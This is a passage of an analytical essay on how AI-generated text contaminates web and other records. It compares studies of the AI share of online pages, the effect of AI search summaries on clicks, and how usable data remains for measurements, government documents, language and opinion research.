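Much of the variation comes from the age of the pages. A crawl contains many pages from before 2022, which lower the overall share, so estimates for new pages are higher. One of the two 35% figures covers pages published over more than three years, while the other covers only pages that were new in mid-2025, so the figures don't confirm each other. The Pew Research Center notes that only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and that these pages aren't a random sample of the web.

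Graphite included only articles and lists, which are cheap to produce with a chatbot and which companies publish to attract visitors. It counted an article as AI-generated only if AI had produced most of it, a stricter rule than the one Dolezal and colleagues used, so its higher share probably reflects the type of page. The study by He and colleagues uses stricter rules still. They classify a site only if it has at least 15 pages with enough prose, and they try not to count sites where a person wrote the text and a model polished it. Their free detector also misses text from the newest models, so they describe 21% as a lower bound.

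The gap between 10% and 33% for English pages is harder to explain, because both teams used the same archive and the same free detector, only a month apart. The detector misses some AI text, and Visokay and colleagues correct for this while Bestvater and colleagues don't. The usual correction is:

corrected share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Here f is the share of human pages the detector wrongly flags, and s is the share of AI pages it catches. With f at 1% and s at 72.5%, correcting for these errors raises the 10% to only about 13%, so most of the difference must have another cause.

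The teams set the detector differently. It flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT in one study and 4.5% of English pages from before 2022 in the other. Visokay and colleagues also removed menus and other repeated material before testing a page, and they left out pages with fewer than 500 characters. Leaving out the shortest pages would raise the share of AI text, because AI text is about twice as common on long pages as on short ones. It is unclear how much each choice contributed to the difference between the studies. The level of AI text on English pages is therefore uncertain by a factor of about three, though it is rising quickly in both studies.

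### Whether the growth will continue

The AI share of online writing may stop rising before machines write nearly everything. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a 2022 report from Europol, the EU's police agency, which estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. The highest estimate in the table is far below that. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles rose to 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and to 48% within two, but has stayed near 50% since early 2025. It suspects that publishers stopped increasing their output of AI articles because these do badly in search results.

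A plateau among new pages would not stop the total from rising. Suppose that each year new pages replace a share q of the web, and that AI writes a share a of the new pages. If the share on the whole web is p, it changes each year by:

q(a − p)

With a at 50%, p approaches 50% more and more slowly. The formula allows for some acceleration after 2024, because a was lower in 2023. But on Graphite's figures, growth should have sped up by only about a fifth after January 2025, whereas Visokay and colleagues found that it sped up by about three-quarters. The plateau may apply only to articles, while AI text continues to spread to other pages, such as small businesses' sites. People may also be using AI to rewrite existing pages.

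Search engines show readers some of this text. He and colleagues ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025. They found that 13.6% of the sites they could classify in the results were mostly machine text, and about two-thirds of the searches returned at least one such site in the top 20 results.

Contamination depends on both the share of AI text and how far that text differs from what people would have written. Dolezal and colleagues scored how positive each page was, and the average was 0.34 for human pages and 0.70 for pages with AI text. If the pages with AI text would otherwise have scored like the human ones, a 35% share of them raises the overall average from 0.34 to 0.47. That is a serious error for anyone using web pages to measure the public mood.

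Pages with AI text were also 33% more similar to one another in meaning. But months with more AI text did not have significantly more factual errors or a significantly more uniform writing style. With only 33 months of data, the study could have missed a modest effect, and a correlation across months doesn't prove that AI was the cause. Still, the same pages may be badly contaminated as evidence of mood but hardly contaminated as evidence of facts. The web as a whole is becoming more contaminated, as the pessimist says, but this is happening much more slowly in some parts than in others, and the contamination may not matter for some purposes.

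### Whether AI makes old records go stale faster

Old records certainly lose relevance. Thomas and colleagues showed that web text had been drifting for almost a decade before ChatGPT. It is harder to show that AI has sped up this drift, because faster change since 2022 could have other causes. The evidence differs between work, language and search.

Employment figures show little effect from AI so far. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but that this had begun before AI became common at work. Changes in employment did not match how exposed different jobs were to AI. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, by the same researchers, describes the 33 months after ChatGPT's release as mostly stable. Those months ended in 2025, so the finding may be out of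 date. Occupation counts can also miss changes within a job. A translator who now spends the day correcting machine output is still counted as a translator, but a description of the job from 2021 would no longer be accurate.

Good evidence shows that AI has caused some change in language. Besides the temporary rise of "delve" in podcasts, Yakura and colleagues found that "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" became more common after ChatGPT's release and have stayed so. But the effect is narrow. Use of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most accelerated about seven times as much as the average for all 3,535 words in the study. A count of everyday words from 2021 is probably no more out of date than it would have been without chatbots.

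*When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) accepts that models favour certain words and that speakers then use those words more. It points out that the stronger claim that people's language is becoming less varied would require evidence that they are giving up the alternatives. A speaker who starts using "meticulous" but keeps using "careful" and "thorough" has a larger vocabulary.

Search behaviour is the clearest case, though some of the best-known figures are weak evidence. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a website, and that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. That period begins seven months before ChatGPT's release, so AI can explain the whole decline only if all of it came after the release.

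Google now puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above many of its search results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that users clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. The study doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference. Google may show them more often for simple questions, where people would have clicked less anyway.

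Agarwal and Sen, writing in ProMarket, describe an experiment that dealt with this problem. More than 1,000 people installed a browser extension in early 2026, and for some of them, chosen at random, it removed the summaries before they could see them. Over two weeks, the appearance of a summary cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and raised the number of searches without any click by 34.5%. People searched just as often as before. The observational figures imply a drop of 47%, so the summaries may well have caused most of it.

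The effect could vary from site to site. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) estimates it for Wikipedia by comparing the search traffic of English articles with that of their German or French versions, which removes trends common to all the languages. In contrast to its results, other research found that the summaries increased engagement on Reddit. Even so, predictions of what people click today will be wrong if they rely on click records from before the summaries, in large part because of AI.

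### Counting the same effect twice

For most targets, this change in clicking either makes the old records stale or contaminates the new ones, but not both, though it is easy to count it twice. An engineer who wants to predict clicks under present conditions will find the old records stale but the new ones suitable, because the summaries' effect is part of the target. For a publisher who wants to know how many visits it would receive without the summaries, the new records are contaminated. The summaries haven't made the old records any staler for this purpose, although other changes since then may have.

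AI makes old records outdated and new ones contaminated when the target includes some of AI's effects and leaves out others. A linguist may want to know which words people choose now, including any they picked up from a chatbot, but not the words in text that a chatbot wrote. In the invented figures for "delve", people's own use rose from 4 to 5 per million words while the web count reached 40. If chatbots caused that rise in people's own use, they made the old count 1 too low and the new count 35 too high. The pessimistic argument is strongest for targets like this one, which are common in research on language and opinion.

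### Whether new records can be clean

The last premise, that nothing can make new records clean, is too strong. Holdout groups, logs and filters all have gaps, but a hospital that plans ahead can obtain records nearly free of its score's influence. Getting clean records from the open web is much harder. Detectors may also become less accurate as models change, which is one reason Dolezal and colleagues suggest giving writers a way to prove that a human wrote their text.

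The premise also doesn't account for how little clean data some tasks need. In the earlier example, 21 randomly sampled current records were about as good a guide to the spelling of "email" as any number of old ones. A linguist who records a few hundred conversations a year, with no chatbot involved, could track the use of many common expressions indefinitely.

Training a language model takes far more text than anyone could collect this way. Dan Klein, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Axios (*AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, 2026) that models are smart because of what people put on the web without AI. No one is likely to commission that much new human writing. For developers who need text in bulk, the premise is close to true. But their text doesn't have to be as clean as a linguist's, since AI text has so far done their models little measurable harm.

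None of the premises holds for every kind of record, so the conclusion has to be judged separately for each kind. Physical measurements, government documents, informal language and opinions about AI give very different results.

### Physical measurements

A rain gauge would give the same readings if ChatGPT had never existed, so its new readings are always both clean and current. Old readings may become a poor guide as the climate changes, but clean new ones replace them, so there is no need to choose between clean and current data.

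Physical measurements can still be contaminated. In the earlier examples, an app changed bus journey times and a sepsis score changed patients' blood pressure. If an AI system controlled the gates of a dam, it would also contaminate measurements of the river's level downstream. A hydrologist who wanted to know the natural flow would then have to measure the river above the dam or use a log of gate openings to correct the readings.

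AI can also alter instrument data before it is stored. If software fills gaps in rainfall data or removes readings it rates as unlikely, the stored figures partly reflect its predictions, and a forecasting model trained on them would learn from those predictions as well as from measured rainfall. An agency can prevent this by keeping the raw readings and marking every figure that software has changed.

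With those precautions, new records of natural quantities continue to be usable, with no obvious end. They would stop being usable if AI systems came to control the quantity being measured, or if agencies kept only the processed data.

### Government documents

Official web pages still contain little AI text, so the period of usable records includes the present. Visokay and colleagues put the share of AI text on .gov addresses at 2.5% in early 2024 and 5.8% in August 2026, while the share on .com addresses rose from 7.0% to 29.5%. Bestvater and colleagues put the .gov share even lower, at about 1%.

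How long .gov sites stay clean enough to use depends on how much AI text the user can accept. On the higher estimates, the AI share on these sites has grown by about 1.3 percentage points a year since early 2024. At that rate it would pass 10% in about 2029 and 20% in about 2037. Growth could easily speed up, as it has on the rest of the web, so these dates are probably toward the late end of the likely range. They also apply only to web pages, and many official documents are PDFs, which may contain more or less AI text.

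For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote a record. If a chatbot drafts a tax form and the government adopts it, people still have to fill it in. A program that answers tax questions needs the newest version of the form, because an older one would lead it to give wrong answers, even if officials wrote all of it. Contamination causes errors only for someone studying how officials write or reason. For instance, a historian who reads a 2026 policy paper to learn what a minister was thinking may be reading a model's stock phrases.

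That kind of study would no longer be possible if officials routinely drafted with chatbots and kept no record of it. Governments could keep it possible by archiving earlier drafts along with the published text and noting where staff had used AI. Old documents can't replace new ones for long, because ministers, laws and policies change.

### Informal language

Everyday language comes closest to fitting the pessimistic argument. Slang changes quickly, so old records soon become outdated, and chatbots now influence both what people post and what they say. On the invented figures given earlier, the old count for "vibe coding" would remain the better one for less than two years. But most of the words people commonly use change far more slowly, so counts of them from 2021 could be useful for decades.

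Nobody knows how contaminated new informal writing is. Visokay and colleagues left out short texts because detectors are unreliable on them. Common Crawl also can't reach pages that require a login. Their 24% therefore doesn't apply to comments, reviews or social media posts, where most public slang appears, and the share there could be much higher or lower.

Unscripted speech is a better source for a linguist who wants to know which words people choose today. This window moves forward with time, like the one for rainfall. It would narrow if podcast hosts started reading AI-written scripts, or if cloned voices became too common and too convincing to exclude. Linguists could also use private messages, with the senders' consent, until phones routinely rewrite what people type.

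For a linguist who wants to know how people would speak without chatbots, the clean period ended soon after November 2022. Recordings from before then will be usable for slow-changing words long after they have become useless for slang. But chatbots' influence on a particular word may fade. Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 has a much weaker preference for "delve" than earlier models. If speakers also stop avoiding the word, its frequency could return to roughly what it would have been, though by then newer models may have made other words fashionable.

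### Opinions about AI

There are no relevant records of opinions about today's AI from before people widely used it. Researchers in 2015 could ask people how they felt about intelligent machines, but they could not ask "Do you trust ChatGPT?" because it did not exist yet, so there are no earlier answers to compare with current ones.

The definition of contamination also doesn't work here, because it depends on what a record would have been without the system, and without ChatGPT there would be no opinions of ChatGPT. A pollster has to look for something narrower, such as answers that a chatbot didn't write, or opinions that a chatbot didn't persuade people to hold. Pollsters can get the first by interviewing people face to face, but the second is much harder to get.

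Opinions from people who don't use chatbots may be clean, but they don't show what users would think if they had never tried one. Dolezal and colleagues surveyed US adults about six possible harms from AI text online, such as the loss of individual writing styles. Among answers that took a side, 88% of those from infrequent users agreed that the harms were real, compared with 76% of those from regular users. Using AI may have reassured the regular users, or people who were already worried may have avoided it. The survey can't show which explanation is right.

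A pollster could instead question the same people before and after they first use a system, or randomly choose who gets early access. Either method would give a usable but short period of records. For each person, it starts when they know enough about the system to have an opinion and ends when they start using it. Bestvater and colleagues report that about half of US adults already use AI chatbots, so each year the people left to ask are fewer and less typical.

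The daily users, 24% of all adults, can still give an opinion of a new model before its release, but they will judge it by the models they already know. No period of records would stay both clean and relevant if nearly everyone had used a similar system, or if people let chatbots answer surveys for them.
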